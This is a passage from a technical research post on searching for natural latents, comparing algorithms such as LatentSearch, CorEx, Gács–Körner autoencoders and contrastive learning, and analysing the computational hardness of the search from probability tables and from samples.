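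At a weight of 1, only mediation counts, and the exact number of heads scores best. At 1.5, the eight bands score best, as they did on total error. At 2, only redundancy counts, and the constant scores best.

### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation needs Λ to be deterministic. If Λ contains N bits of its own noise, then I(X; Λ) = k − N, and maximising S at fixed k minimises the mediation error plus the noise. A search could then reject a good mediator because it is noisy. For stochastic latents, the remedy is to charge for I(X; Λ) instead of H(Λ). The total stochastic error equals

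TC(X) + (n + 1) I(X; Λ) − 2S,

so the right price is still (n + 1)/2, but the search no longer pays for noise.

Fixing k exactly causes a second difficulty, because the groupings of a finite table's cells have only certain entropies. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree 10% of the time. The 15 groupings of the four cells have nine different entropies, none of them between 0.57 and 0.99 bits. The only grouping with an entropy of 0.47 bits separates agreement from disagreement. Neither bit alone gives any information about whether the two agree, so S is zero. The mediation error is 1 bit, compared with 0.53 bits for a constant latent.

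Requiring an entropy of at most k does not solve this. The latent that singles out the case X1 = 0, X2 = 1 has an entropy of 0.29 bits and a sum S of 0.10 bits. With a limit of 0.3 bits, maximising S would choose it over a constant, whose sum is zero. But its mediation error is 0.71 bits and its redundancy errors add up to 0.47 bits, so the constant is better on every error. A penalty of at least 1 per bit of entropy avoids the mistake, because the penalty then exceeds the latent's sum. However, a penalty can never select a latent that is slightly worse than a weighted average of two others, even if that latent has the balance of sum and entropy someone wants. In large tables there are so many groupings that gaps between entropies matter less.

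Daniel C also suggested turning a stochastic latent into a deterministic one by measuring I(X; Λ) and then finding, among groupings with that entropy, the one with the largest sum. If this grouping shares as much information with each observable as the original latent did, the mediation error is unchanged. The post bounds each deterministic redundancy error by twice the stochastic bound, but the chain rule shows that each one equals the stochastic error it replaces.

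The recipe fails when no such grouping exists. For two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, the best noisy latent found so far has a total error of 0.275 bits and carries 0.63 bits of information about the observables. The grouping with the nearest entropy, 0.61 bits, records whether the bits agree and, if they differ, which one is 1. Its total error is 1.89 bits, almost four times the error of a constant latent.

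The sum takes less computation to evaluate than the original conditions, but it is no easier to optimise. The mediation error involves a joint entropy over all the observables, which for 20 binary observables means about a million combinations for each latent value. The sum needs only 20 small tables, each relating Λ to one observable. The post describes the sum as "likely computationally easier" to optimise, without giving an argument, but at fixed k the sum and the errors have the same optima, including the poor local ones. The number of groupings is also unchanged, and finding the best grouping is NP-hard in closely related problems.

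### Between the largest redund and the smallest mediator

For two observables and a deterministic latent, the identity for the redundancy errors can be rearranged as

k = I(X1; X2) + H(Λ | X1) + H(Λ | X2) − I(X1; X2 | Λ).

An exact redund therefore has at most I(X1; X2) bits of entropy, and an exact mediator has at least that much. Daniel C used the largest redund and the smallest mediator to divide the possible values of k into three ranges. When k is below the entropy of the largest redund, the latent can gain entropy and explain more dependence without any redundancy error. When k is above the entropy of the smallest mediator, the latent can lose entropy without any mediation error. Improving one condition requires worsening the other only when k is between these two entropies.

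The component label that the graph search finds is the largest redund, and all other exact deterministic redunds are functions of it. There may be no mediator that is a function of every other mediator. If there is one, the post shows that the smallest mediator carries the same information as it. For the two bits that disagree 10% of the time, copies of X1 and X2 tie as the smallest mediators among the groupings, and neither determines the other. A search for the smallest mediator can therefore return different answers on different runs, and the result may lack the uniqueness that makes natural latents useful for translation.

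A small entropy gap between the smallest mediator M and the largest redund R guarantees a good natural latent. M determines R, and so does each observable Xi, so H(M | Xi) can't exceed H(M) − H(R). The post also claims the converse, that a good approximate latent exists only if the gap is small, but the noisy 4×4 table is a counterexample when M and R are defined exactly. In that table, R is a constant and M has about 1 bit of entropy, so the gap is all of M's entropy, even though the block label has a total error of only 0.08 bits. Allowing the redund an error of 0.08 bits closes the gap, so the size of the gap is informative only after someone chooses a tolerance.

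### LatentSearch

Some existing algorithms approach the range from the mediator's end. Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2020), in *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference*, introduced LatentSearch to tell whether a simple hidden cause could account for the correlation between two variables. Given the full probability table, it minimises

I(X1; X2 | Λ) + β H(Λ),

where β sets the charge for complexity. Each run has three steps.

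1. Start from a random rule P(Λ | x1, x2).
2. Use the table to calculate P(Λ | x1), P(Λ | x2) and P(Λ) under the current rule.
3. Replace the rule with P(Λ | x1) P(Λ | x2) / P(Λ)^(1−β), rescaled so that the probabilities in each cell add to 1, and return to step 2.

With β = 0, step 3 is Bayes' rule for two pieces of evidence that are independent given Λ. If X1 and X2 meet that condition, the update leaves the distribution of Λ given X1 and X2 unchanged. A positive β favours latent values that are already common, so the latent tends to concentrate on fewer values.

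Kocaoglu and colleagues proved that the algorithm can stop only at rules that are stationary points of the loss. They proved convergence only for β = 1, though they observed it in their experiments for all β up to 1. At β = 1, the limit is a local minimum or a saddle point unless the run starts at a local maximum. But a constant latent is already optimal at β = 1, because its loss is I(X1; X2) and the loss can never fall below that.

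A short argument covers the useful settings too. The loss equals I(X1; X2) plus

I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(Λ; X1) − I(Λ; X2) + β H(Λ).

The last three terms are concave in the rule, so their tangents at the current rule lie on or above them. Calculating the first term with the old P(Λ) instead of the new one also gives an upper bound. Both bounds are exact at the current rule, and step 3 selects the rule that minimises their sum, so the update never raises the loss for any β. The search can still end at a poor local optimum. Because the update multiplies probabilities, any probability that reaches zero stays at zero.

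LatentSearch has no explicit redundancy condition, but its entropy penalty partly serves as one. For a deterministic latent, the loss is a constant minus [S − (1 + β)k], so the weight per bit is 1 + β. At β = ½ the weight is 1.5, and the loss ranks groupings exactly by their total error. For noisy latents, the same setting is a compromise, because twice the loss, minus I(X1; X2), is the average of the total stochastic error and the total deterministic error. In their main application, Kocaoglu and colleagues instead ran the algorithm at many values of β and kept the lowest-entropy latent whose mediation error was below a threshold, which amounts to looking for the smallest mediator.

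Their first test used 100 random distributions of each size, each with a known hidden cause of at most one bit. They measured how often LatentSearch found a latent with less entropy than the true cause, and its performance declined slowly as the number of values per variable grew towards 30. *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reported that the algorithm converged much faster than gradient descent and reached better solutions. Each update takes little compute because it visits every cell only once for each latent value. For Carol's coin and an eight-valued latent, an update handles about 8 million numbers.

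The most informative test for our purposes used real cause-effect pairs from the Tübingen collection. With a mediation threshold of 0.001, the smallest mediator that LatentSearch found usually had at least 80% of the entropy of the simpler variable. If these mediators are close to the smallest possible, most of the pairs have no small mediator. The redundancy errors of an exact deterministic mediator with entropy k add up to k − I(X1; X2), so such a mediator could be a good natural latent only if the two variables shared about 80% of the simpler one's entropy.

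### CorEx

CorEx (Correlation Explanation) can handle thousands of observables, whereas LatentSearch handles two. In *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) chose a latent with a fixed number of values to maximise TC(X) − TC(X | Λ), the amount of dependence among the observables that the latent explains. This equals S − I(X; Λ), so the CorEx objective penalises I(X; Λ) with a weight of 1 and has no term for redundancy.

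For a single latent, the update is

P_new(Λ | x) ∝ P(Λ) × ∏i [P(Λ | xi) / P(Λ)]^α,

with α = 1. For two observables this is LatentSearch with β = 0. The formula matters most when there are many observables. A rule for n binary observables has 2^n entries, but the update builds every entry from P(Λ) and n small tables. CorEx estimates those tables from samples and calculates the latent only for combinations that occur in the data, so the cost of each pass grows linearly with the number of observables.

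To learn several latents at once, CorEx gives each observable a separate weight α for each latent and gradually moves the weights towards 0 or 1, so that each observable ends up in one group. It can then treat the latents as new observables and build a second layer. The search finds only local optima, so *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016), which applies the method to topics in text, recommends running it from several random starts.

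The weights can be set to restore redundancy. With the same α for every observable, the update maximises αS − I(X; Λ), which is equivalent to maximising S − I(X; Λ)/α. Setting α = 2/(n + 1) therefore minimises the total stochastic error, with strong redundancy for more than two observables. The upper-bound argument for LatentSearch also applies here, so no update raises the error. For two fair bits, α is 2/3, and the update stops under the same condition that the best noisy latent satisfied in the search over 2×2 tables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan did not propose or test this setting, but it would be a natural first choice for someone adapting an existing program.

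Their synthetic test shows how far the standard version is from strong redundancy. Each hidden parent variable had c visible children, and each child showed its parent's value with probability 2/c and was otherwise blank. They chose this design so that no single child would reveal the parent. With 16 children and a parent equally likely to be 0 or 1, one child gives 0.125 bits about the parent, while all 16 give 0.88. Leaving out one child loses only 0.02 bits, so the parent comes close to satisfying weak redundancy but is far from satisfying strong redundancy. CorEx recovered these groups of children in large problems where the standard clustering methods failed.

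On real data, CorEx sorted 50 personality questions, answered by about 10,000 people, into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the test's designers intended. On 4,170 genetic variables from 952 people, it found latents that closely matched gender and several regions of origin. On newsgroup posts, some of its latents identified individual authors perfectly, because those authors ended every post with a long quotation that the preprocessing had failed to remove. The words of such a quotation nearly always appear together, so whether the quotation is present may well be a natural latent over them with low errors, even though it is uninteresting.

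### Neural methods for finding what two views share

Other algorithms take redundancy as a constraint and look for the largest latent that satisfies it. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) relaxed the classical definition of common information so that a neural network could approximate it for images. The method maximises I(Xi; Λ) subject to P(Λ | x1) = P(Λ | x2) for every pair (x1, x2) that can occur. The graph search imposed the same condition at the two ends of every edge, so the exact solution is again the component label, perhaps with added noise.

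A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses each input into a noisy code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from it. Kleinman and colleagues give each of the two views its own encoder and split the code into a common part and a part private to that view. The training loss has four components:

- the error in reconstructing both views;
- the average KL divergence between the two encoders' distributions for the common part;
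- a small charge for information in the common part;
- a larger charge for information in the private parts, which makes it worthwhile to store shared information in the common part.

The second component limits the stochastic redundancy error for natural latents. If we draw Λ from the first view's encoder, I(Λ; X2 | X1) is zero, and the average divergence is an upper bound on I(Λ; X1 | X2). Because this component is a penalty rather than an exact requirement, the method can keep a shared feature that noise occasionally corrupts, which the graph search can't do.

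No component measures mediation. The main test could not reveal this omission, because the images in each pair had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, while their colours varied independently. The shared factors were therefore an exact natural latent, with 8.9 bits of entropy. The common code contained at least 8.5 of those bits and almost no information about the colours. If the colours had been correlated but not identical, the common code could have omitted them and still satisfied the redundancy penalty. One way to detect this would be to measure the dependence between the two private codes.

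Kleinman and colleagues also proved that their method recovers the common information, but only if the networks can express any function, the common part has no penalty, and the private parts have a penalty weight below 1. Their experiments used penalty weights of 0.1 and 10, so the theorem does not directly explain the results. In the image test, the network's estimate of the common information was 15.0 bits, well above the true value of 8.9. Kleinman and colleagues note that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The experiments took about three days in total on a single GPU.

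Contrastive learning dispenses with reconstruction. It trains an encoder to give similar codes to two views of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, and different codes to views of different items. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analysed an idealised version that minimises

E[‖g(X1) − g(X2)‖²] − H(g(X1)),

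where g is the encoder. The first term asks the views to agree, which is redundancy. The second rewards entropy, so the encoder should keep everything on which the views can agree. The objective therefore aims at the largest redund.

Their theorem assumes that a smooth, invertible process generates each view from "content", which is identical in both views, and "style", which may change. If every style variable has some chance of changing and the code has as many dimensions as the content, the encoder that best satisfies an idealised contrastive objective recovers the content up to an invertible transformation. Common contrastive objectives approach the idealised one as the number of comparison items grows.

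The content need not be a mediator. In three of the four simulations that von Kügelgen and colleagues ran, each style variable had a 25% chance of being copied exactly into the second view. Two exact copies of a continuous variable share infinitely many digits, so the mediation error of the content is infinite. The learned code still explained at least 98% of the variation in the content. An algorithm can therefore recover a redund almost perfectly even when no natural latent resembles it.

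Tests on rendered images showed that what training finds may also differ from the theorem's optimum. When the two views were small random crops, the code predicted the background colour perfectly but predicted which of seven objects was present no better than chance. Adding random colour changes to the same crops raised object recognition to 100%. The crops must therefore have contained enough information to identify the object, but the encoder had learned the easier shared feature instead. The result also depends strongly on the choice of observables, since changing how the views are made changes what they share.

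| Method | Quantity it optimises | Input | Condition it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSearch | Mediation error plus a charge for entropy | Full table for two observables | Explicit redundancy |
| CorEx | Dependence explained by the latent | Samples of many discrete observables | Redundancy |
| Gács–Körner autoencoder | Reconstruction and agreement between two encoders | Paired samples | Mediation |
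| Contrastive learning | Agreement between codes, with high entropy | Paired samples | Mediation |

The two kinds of method can check each other. Suppose LatentSearch or CorEx returns a mediator M, and one of the neural methods returns a redund R for the same observables. Then

H(M | Xi) ≤ H(R | Xi) + H(M | R).

If R nearly determines M, the mediator is also redundant and is therefore a good natural latent. If it does not, the data may have no natural latent, or one of the searches may have stopped at a poor optimum. Continuous codes would also have to be rounded before using this inequality, and the entropies are difficult to estimate from limited samples.

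## How hard is the search when the whole distribution is written out?

An algorithm with the full probability table can find an exact natural latent in one pass. Nobody appears to have proved whether finding the best approximate one is easy or hard. Several closely related problems are NP-hard, and one of these results becomes a theorem about natural latents if we limit how many values the latent may take.

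### Two measures of size

A table over 30 binary variables has about a billion entries, which a well-equipped computer can hold in memory. Adding ten more variables makes the table about a thousand times larger.

The number of possible groupings grows much faster. Ten values can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and 20 values in about 5 × 10¹³ ways. A program that tests a million groupings per second would finish in about a tenth of a second for ten values, but would need 20 months for 20 values. Two observables with 20 values each have a table of 400 cells, and the number of ways to group those cells has over 600 digits.

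Having this many candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, because the graph search for exact natural latents has just as many groupings to choose from but needs to test only one. Computer scientists judge hardness by whether a polynomial-time method exists, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which here is the table.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time. For example, finding 50 people in a crowd of 1,000 who all know each other may be hard, but checking a list of 50 names is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The usual proof that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which quickly translates every instance of a known hard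 problem into an instance of the new one. Such a proof concerns the worst inputs, and typical inputs may still be easy.

### An exact mediator is a factorisation of the table

If Λ has k values and X1 and X2 are exactly independent given Λ, then

P(x1, x2) = Σλ P(λ) P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ).

Each term of the sum is a rank-one table, whose rows are all multiples of one another. An exact mediator therefore splits the table into k rank-one parts with no negative entries, which is called a nonnegative matrix factorisation. Conversely, any such factorisation defines a mediator Λ, whose value in each cell is drawn with probabilities proportional to what each part contributes to that cell.

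Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that finding an exact nonnegative factorisation is NP-hard. He restated the problem geometrically. Each value of X1 gives a distribution over X2, which can be plotted as a point. A mediator adds k distributions, one for each latent value, and every original point must be a weighted average of them. The problem is then to decide whether k corners can enclose all the points while staying in the region where every probability is at least zero.

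If the points lie on a line, two corners suffice, because we can place them at the ends of the permitted segment. With three corners, we may have to choose where to place them. One of Vavasis's building blocks corresponds to the following table, with probabilities in units of 1/32.

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| X1 = 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
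| X1 = 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| X1 = 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The permitted region is a square, the rows are four points in it, and exactly two triangles inside the square contain all four points. The table therefore has exactly two mediators with three values, apart from relabelling. Vavasis used the choice between the two triangles to represent a true-or-false variable. By combining many such blocks in a higher-dimensional space, he built tables that have a factorisation exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies a given list of logical conditions. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the NP-hard problem 3-SAT.

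The problem is easier when k is small and fixed. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gave an algorithm for an m × n table whose running time grows as mn to the power k²2ᵏ. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent is 72 for k = 3. Ankur Moitra later reduced the exponent to a multiple of k². Arora and colleagues also showed that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k, unless 3-SAT is much easier than computer scientists expect.

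For unrestricted k, *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) shows that the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It also corrects several well-known works that credited Vavasis with proving the problem NP-complete. Vavasis proved that it is NP-hard but left open whether it is in NP.

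### Why the hardness does not carry over directly

Every exact natural latent is an exact mediator, but exact redundancy also requires the parts of the factorisation to be separate blocks that share no row or column. The graph search finds these blocks in polynomial time, so Vavasis's reduction can't extend to exact natural latents unless P = NP.

His building block shows how different the two problems are. Row 3 has no zeros, so all the values belong to one connected component. Since the observables also aren't independent, the table has no exact natural latent. Neither of the two mediators is a good approximate natural latent, because each has stochastic redundancy errors that sum to 0.91 bits, while a constant latent has a total error of 0.30 bits.

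The graph search can't find approximate natural latents. But approximate redundancy still imposes structure on the table, and this structure resembles a condition that makes factorisation easy.

### Separability and near-anchors

A factorisation is separable if each latent value has an anchor, which is a value of X1 that occurs only with that latent value. In a collection of documents where the latent is a topic, an anchor is a word that appears in only one topic. Arora and colleagues proved that if a separable factorisation exists, we can find one in time polynomial in the size of the table and in k. The conditional distributions given the anchors are the corners of a region that contains the distributions given every other value of X1, so the algorithm only has to find the corners.

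Exact redundancy is a stronger condition than separability. It makes every value of X1 and every value of X2 an anchor, so any table with an exact natural latent is separable.

Approximate redundancy gives near-anchors, which are values of X1 that indicate a particular latent value with high probability. Suppose the best guess of Λ from X1 is wrong with probability δ, which is at most half of H(Λ | X1) in bits. For any latent value with probability p greater than δ, some value of X1 indicates it with an error probability of at most δ/p, because otherwise the wrong guesses would add up to more than δ. For example, if the latent has ten equally likely values and H(Λ | X1) is 0.02 bits, then δ is at most 1% and every latent value has a near-anchor that is right at least 90% of the time. Latent values rarer than δ have no such guarantee.

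For latents with few values, this suggests trying every set of k values of X1 as near-anchors, grouping each remaining value with the anchor whose distribution over X2 is most similar to its own, and computing the errors of the result. With 100 values of X1 and k = 3, there are only 161,700 sets to try. For larger k, the separable algorithm could choose the anchors instead.

No published theorem appears to guarantee that either method finds a nearly optimal natural latent. Arora and colleagues' algorithm tolerates noise under certain assumptions, but a small error in bits limits the noise only on average. A value of X1 that occurs once in 10,000 draws can have almost any distribution over X2 and still add very little to the total error. An algorithm that looks for corners could easily mistake that value's row for a corner. Natural latents may also leave some dependence unexplained, so the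 remaining rows need not be exact mixtures of the corners.

### Approximation can turn an easy problem into a hard one

The approximate problem can be hard even when the exact one is easy. For example, it is easy to decide whether a table is exactly the sum of two rank-one tables with no negative entries. But *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) shows that when no exact split exists, finding the two such tables whose sum is closest to the original, measured by squared differences, is NP-hard, even if the original's entries are whole numbers of moderate size.

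Vandaele's reduction starts from the problem of finding a large clique in a graph, meaning a set of vertices that are all connected to each other. It encodes the graph in very small differences between the table's entries. For a graph with ten vertices, changing the size of the largest clique by one changes the lowest squared error by only about one part in a million. The proof therefore shows that finding the very best approximation is hard, but a good one could still be easy to find. Arora and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding a good approximation. If a factorisation with k parts has relative error ε, the algorithm finds one with an error proportional to √ε, in polynomial time for fixed k and ε.

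The same could be true of natural latents, but Vandaele's theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem measures error by squared differences instead of bits, and it doesn't require the latent to be recoverable from either observable.

### Choosing the best grouping of one observable

A closer relative asks for a deterministic latent that depends only on X1. We sort the values of X1 into at most k groups so that the group label Λ preserves as much information about X2 as possible. Since Λ is a function of X1, the information lost is exactly the mediation error:

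I(X1; X2) − I(Λ; X2) = I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The redundancy error H(Λ | X1) is zero, so H(Λ | X2) is the only part of the natural latent condition that this problem leaves out.

Restricting the search to groupings of X1 can multiply the smallest achievable error by any factor, as the channel example showed, but the absolute increase is small if a good latent with few values exists. Take such a latent with k values, and let Γ be the best guess of it from X1. If the guess is wrong with probability δ ≤ ½, then a standard result, Fano's inequality, implies that the total error of Γ exceeds that of the original latent by at most

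2 [h(δ) + δ log(k − 1)].

With two values and a 1% chance of a wrong guess, this is 0.16 bits. So when a latent has few values, it is reasonable to look for it among the groupings of X1.

Mumey and Gedeon (2003), in *Optimal Mutual Information Quantization is NP-complete*, proved that finding the best grouping is hard even for two groups. Their reduction starts from the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two sets with equal sums. Take the numbers 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which sum to 30. Let X1 have five values with probabilities 3/30, 5/30 and so on, and let X2 be a copy of X1. A two-group label Λ then preserves H(Λ) bits of information about X2. This reaches its maximum of one bit only if the two groups are equally likely, as they are when 6 and 9 form one group and 3, 5 and 7 form the other.

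In these tables X2 always equals X1, so every grouping satisfies redundancy exactly and its total error is just its mediation error. If the latent has at most two values, its mediation error is at least H(X1) − 1 bits, and only an equal division achieves this minimum. A noisy latent can't do better, because any noise reduces the information that its two values carry about X1. Mumey and Gedeon's reduction therefore also proves, though they did not state it, that deciding how small a natural latent's total error can be is NP-hard if the latent may have at most two values. This holds for both stochastic and deterministic natural latents.

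The problem is hard only because of the limit on the number of values. Without that limit, a copy of X1 is an exact natural latent, and the graph search finds it immediately. The hard cases also require probabilities with many digits. If we change the 9 in the list to a 10, the list can't be divided equally, but the best label still carries within 0.001 bits of one bit. A standard method solves the two-set problem in time proportional to the length of the list multiplied by its sum, so probabilities with six decimal places are easy to handle.

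The limit on the number of latent values still matters in practice, because search programs usually fix that number in advance. Dividing numbers into many groups with equal sums is hard even when the numbers are small. But finding a division with nearly equal sums is usually easy, so a stronger result would have to rule out good approximations too.

### When good approximations are hard to find

Cicalese and Laber (2018) proved a result of this stronger kind in *Information theoretical clustering is hard to approximate*. Unless P = NP, for some constant factor greater than 1, no polynomial-time method can always find a grouping whose mediation error is within that factor of the minimum. This holds even if all values of X1 are equally likely.

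Each hard table is built from a graph, where X1 is an edge chosen at random and X2 is one of its two ends, also chosen at random. If a group consists of p edges that all meet at one vertex, the dependence left between X1 and X2 within the group is ½ log p bits. Two edges that meet therefore leave half a bit, while two that don't meet leave a full bit. The best grouping therefore collects edges around shared vertices, and how well it can do this with k groups depends on whether k vertices are enough to touch every edge. Even closely approximating the smallest such set of vertices is NP-hard.

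Unlike Mumey and Gedeon's tables, these tables do not give a result about natural latents. A vertex at the outer end of one group often belongs to other groups too, so X2 may not reveal Λ, and the construction does not bound this uncertainty. The theorem also depends on the limit of k groups, because giving each edge its own group leaves no mediation error.

Cicalese and Laber cite an approximation algorithm by Chaudhuri and McGregor for n equally likely values, whose error is within a factor proportional to log n of the minimum. The problem is no longer hard if X2 is binary. We can then order the values of X1 by the probability that X2 = 1 given that value, and the best groups are consecutive in that order. *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2011) gives an algorithm that finds the optimum in time proportional to n³ at worst.

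### Adding redundancy leads to a graph-cutting problem

For a grouping of X1, adding the redundancy error H(Λ | X2) to the mediation error gives

total error = I(X1; X2) − [H(Λ) − 2 H(Λ | X2)].

The search should therefore maximise the expression in brackets. It no longer needs a limit on the number of groups, because unnecessary distinctions that X2 doesn't reveal now lower the score.

Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Functions*, studied this expression as a way to compress two correlated data sources. Their system sends the shared part only once, and a helper corrects any mismatches. Salamatian et al. maximise H(Λ) − w H(Λ | X2), where w is the penalty on the helper's corrections. When w = 2, this is the same problem as finding the natural latent with the lowest total error among the groupings of X1. If w is large enough, the solution is the component label that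 the graph search finds.

For two groups, Salamatian and colleagues related the problem to finding a sparse cut in a graph, the two-way split that Cheeger's inequality concerns. Finding the sparsest cut is NP-hard in general, and they concluded that their problem is hard too. They proposed an approximate solution based on the same singular values that we used to recover blocks from a noisy table.

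This resemblance does not prove that the search is hard. The two problems have the same solution for some value of w, which may depend on the table, but minimising the total error of a natural latent requires w = 2. At that value, the score depends on entropies, and the best division may not be the sparsest cut. The hardness result for sparse cuts also concerns divisions into two parts, while a natural latent can use any number of groups.

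### What a hardness proof would have to show

To prove that the unrestricted problem is NP-hard, someone would need to translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into a probability table and an error threshold t, in polynomial time, so that:

- if the answer to the original question is yes, some latent over the table has a total error of at most t;
- if the answer is no, every latent has a total error above t, however many values it has and however noisy it is.

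The threshold must be greater than zero, because the exact case is easy, and low enough to exclude the trivial latents (a constant or a copy of either observable). None of the reductions above meets the condition for "no" instances. Mumey and Gedeon's tables all have a perfect latent once we remove the limit on how many values the latent can take, and Cicalese and Laber's proof doesn't count redundancy errors.

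A large gap in error between "yes" and "no" instances would simplify the hardness proof. Suppose every "yes" instance has a deterministic latent with error at most t, while in every "no" instance all deterministic latents have error above 7t. The best deterministic latent has less than 7 times the error of the best stochastic one, so every stochastic latent in a "no" instance would have error above t. The proof could then ignore stochastic latents, and it would also show that no polynomial-time method can always come within a factor of 7 of the best deterministic latent.

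Proving that the problem is easy to approximate would require a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is always within a constant factor of the minimum. The spectral method doesn't have this guarantee, because Cheeger's inequality doesn't bound the mediation error.

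## How hard is the search when only samples are available?

Finding an exact natural latent from samples can be as hard as breaking a cryptographic code. Nobody appears to have published such an example, but we can derive one from standard definitions in cryptography.

### A natural latent hidden by encryption

A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse for nearly all inputs. A standard candidate, f(r), raises a fixed number g to the power r and keeps the remainder after division by a prime p. For a suitable g, every r from 1 to p − 1 gives a different result, so f is a permutation of these numbers. With p = 7 and g = 3, the results for r = 1 to 6 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Anyone can recover r from f(r) by looking through this list, but nobody knows a practical way to recover it on an ordinary computer when p has 600 digits.

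A hard-core bit h(r) is quick to compute from r, but no efficient method can guess it from f(r) noticeably better than a coin flip. For this function, h(r) can be 1 if r lies in the upper half of its range and 0 otherwise. "Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of digits of p.

For each sample, we choose a fair bit b, draw r1 and r2 independently at random, and set

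Xi = (f(ri), h(ri) XOR b),

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Suppose p = 7, X1 = (6, 1) and X2 = (5, 0). The 6 comes from r = 3, whose hard-core bit is 0, so b = 1. The 5 comes from r = 5, whose hard-core bit is 1, so again b = 1.

Each observable determines b, and the observables are independent given b because r1 and r2 are. So b is an exact natural latent with one bit of entropy. If each observable uses a separate fair bit instead of the shared b, the observables are independent, and an exact natural latent carries no information about them.

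No efficient test can distinguish samples of the first kind from samples of the second. Suppose we start with samples that share b and replace the last entry of one observable at a time with a fair coin flip. After all the replacements, we have samples of the second kind. By the definition of a hard-core bit, each replacement has a negligible effect on the result of any efficient test. There are only polynomially many replacements, so their total effect is also negligible.

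An efficient search for a good latent also fails. Suppose an efficient program computes a latent Λ from X1 and X2, with both deterministic redundancy errors at most 0.01 bits. If we keep X1 and b but redraw X2, Λ changes at most 0.7% of the time, because X1 almost determines it. The same holds if we redraw X1 and keep X2. An efficient test could measure these rates, so they must be nearly the same when the observables are independent. For independent observables, redrawing X2 and then X1 gives an entirely new pair, yet Λ changes at most 1.4% of the time. Λ must therefore take a single value at least 98.6% of the time in both kinds of data. It carries almost no information about b, so its mediation error is at least 0.98 bits, compared with 1 bit for a constant.

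The search is limited by computation rather than data. Someone with unlimited computing power could invert f and check whether the two hidden bits match in each sample. Twenty samples would be enough, because 20 matches in a row would occur by chance only about once in a million. Without that power, even a searcher who is told that the samples share a bit, and so knows that an exact natural latent exists, can't compute its value for any sample.

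This is consistent with the fast method for probability tables. For p = 7, each observable has 12 possible values, and the graph search quickly splits the 144-cell table into two components, one for each value of b. For a 600-digit prime, a single sample still fits on one page, but the number of cells in the table has about 1,200 digits, so the search would have to read a table too large to write down.

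The example assumes that one-way permutations exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and also unproved. Quanta Magazine notes that the internet protocols for sending credit card numbers already rely on a similar assumption, that one-way functions exist. With its stronger assumption, the example shows a stronger kind of hardness than the NP-hardness results for tables, because nearly every set of samples is hard, whereas those results concern only the worst inputs.

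### A latent that is easy to compute but hard to find

In the encrypted example, only someone with unlimited computing power could use the latent, even after learning what it is. A second construction, based on a problem called learning parity with noise, removes this limitation.

Each sample consists of n random bits and a label. The label is 1 if a fixed, secret subset of the bit positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, but noise flips the label in a small share of samples. Without noise, slightly more than n samples are enough to find the subset by solving linear equations. With noise, the equations contradict one another, and computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method for finding the subset exists.

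Noisy parity can hide a fair bit b shared by two observables, X1 and X2. Each observable consists of n random bits and a label, which is the parity of the bits at the same secret subset of positions, XORed with b. Noise flips each label 1% of the time. Someone who knows the subset can quickly decode b from either observable with 99% accuracy. The bit decoded from X1 is a good latent because it mediates exactly and leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty given X2, while a constant has a total error of 0.86 bits.

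A searcher who doesn't know the subset can XOR the two observables position by position, which cancels b and leaves an ordinary noisy parity sample with a noise rate of about 2%. The rest of the data is random and carries no further information about the secret. Under the usual form of the conjecture, in which noisy parity samples are indistinguishable from random bits, no efficient search could detect that the observables are related.

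Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, showed that learning hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step and produces an observation at each one. Four hidden states are enough to produce noisy parity data, because the state only has to store the current bit and the parity so far.

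Mossel and Roch also traced the difficulty to the parity model's transitions. Each one discards the previous bit, so its table of transition probabilities has determinant zero and different hidden states can lead to identical futures. They proved that an algorithm can learn a model in polynomial time from a polynomial number of samples if every determinant is far enough from zero and no hidden state is too rare.

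One of the methods they use, due to Chang, is encouraging for natural latents with few values. Take three observables that are independent given Λ, and suppose that X1, X2 and Λ all have k values. Let A be the matrix of probabilities P(X2 = j | X1 = i), and let B contain P(X2 = j, X3 = c | X1 = i) for one fixed value c. Then

B A⁻¹ = U D U⁻¹,

where U contains the probabilities P(Λ = λ | X1 = i) and D is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities P(X3 = c | Λ = λ). If the diagonal entries differ, the eigenvectors of B A⁻¹ give U, which is the rule for recovering the latent from X1. Both A and B can be estimated from samples.

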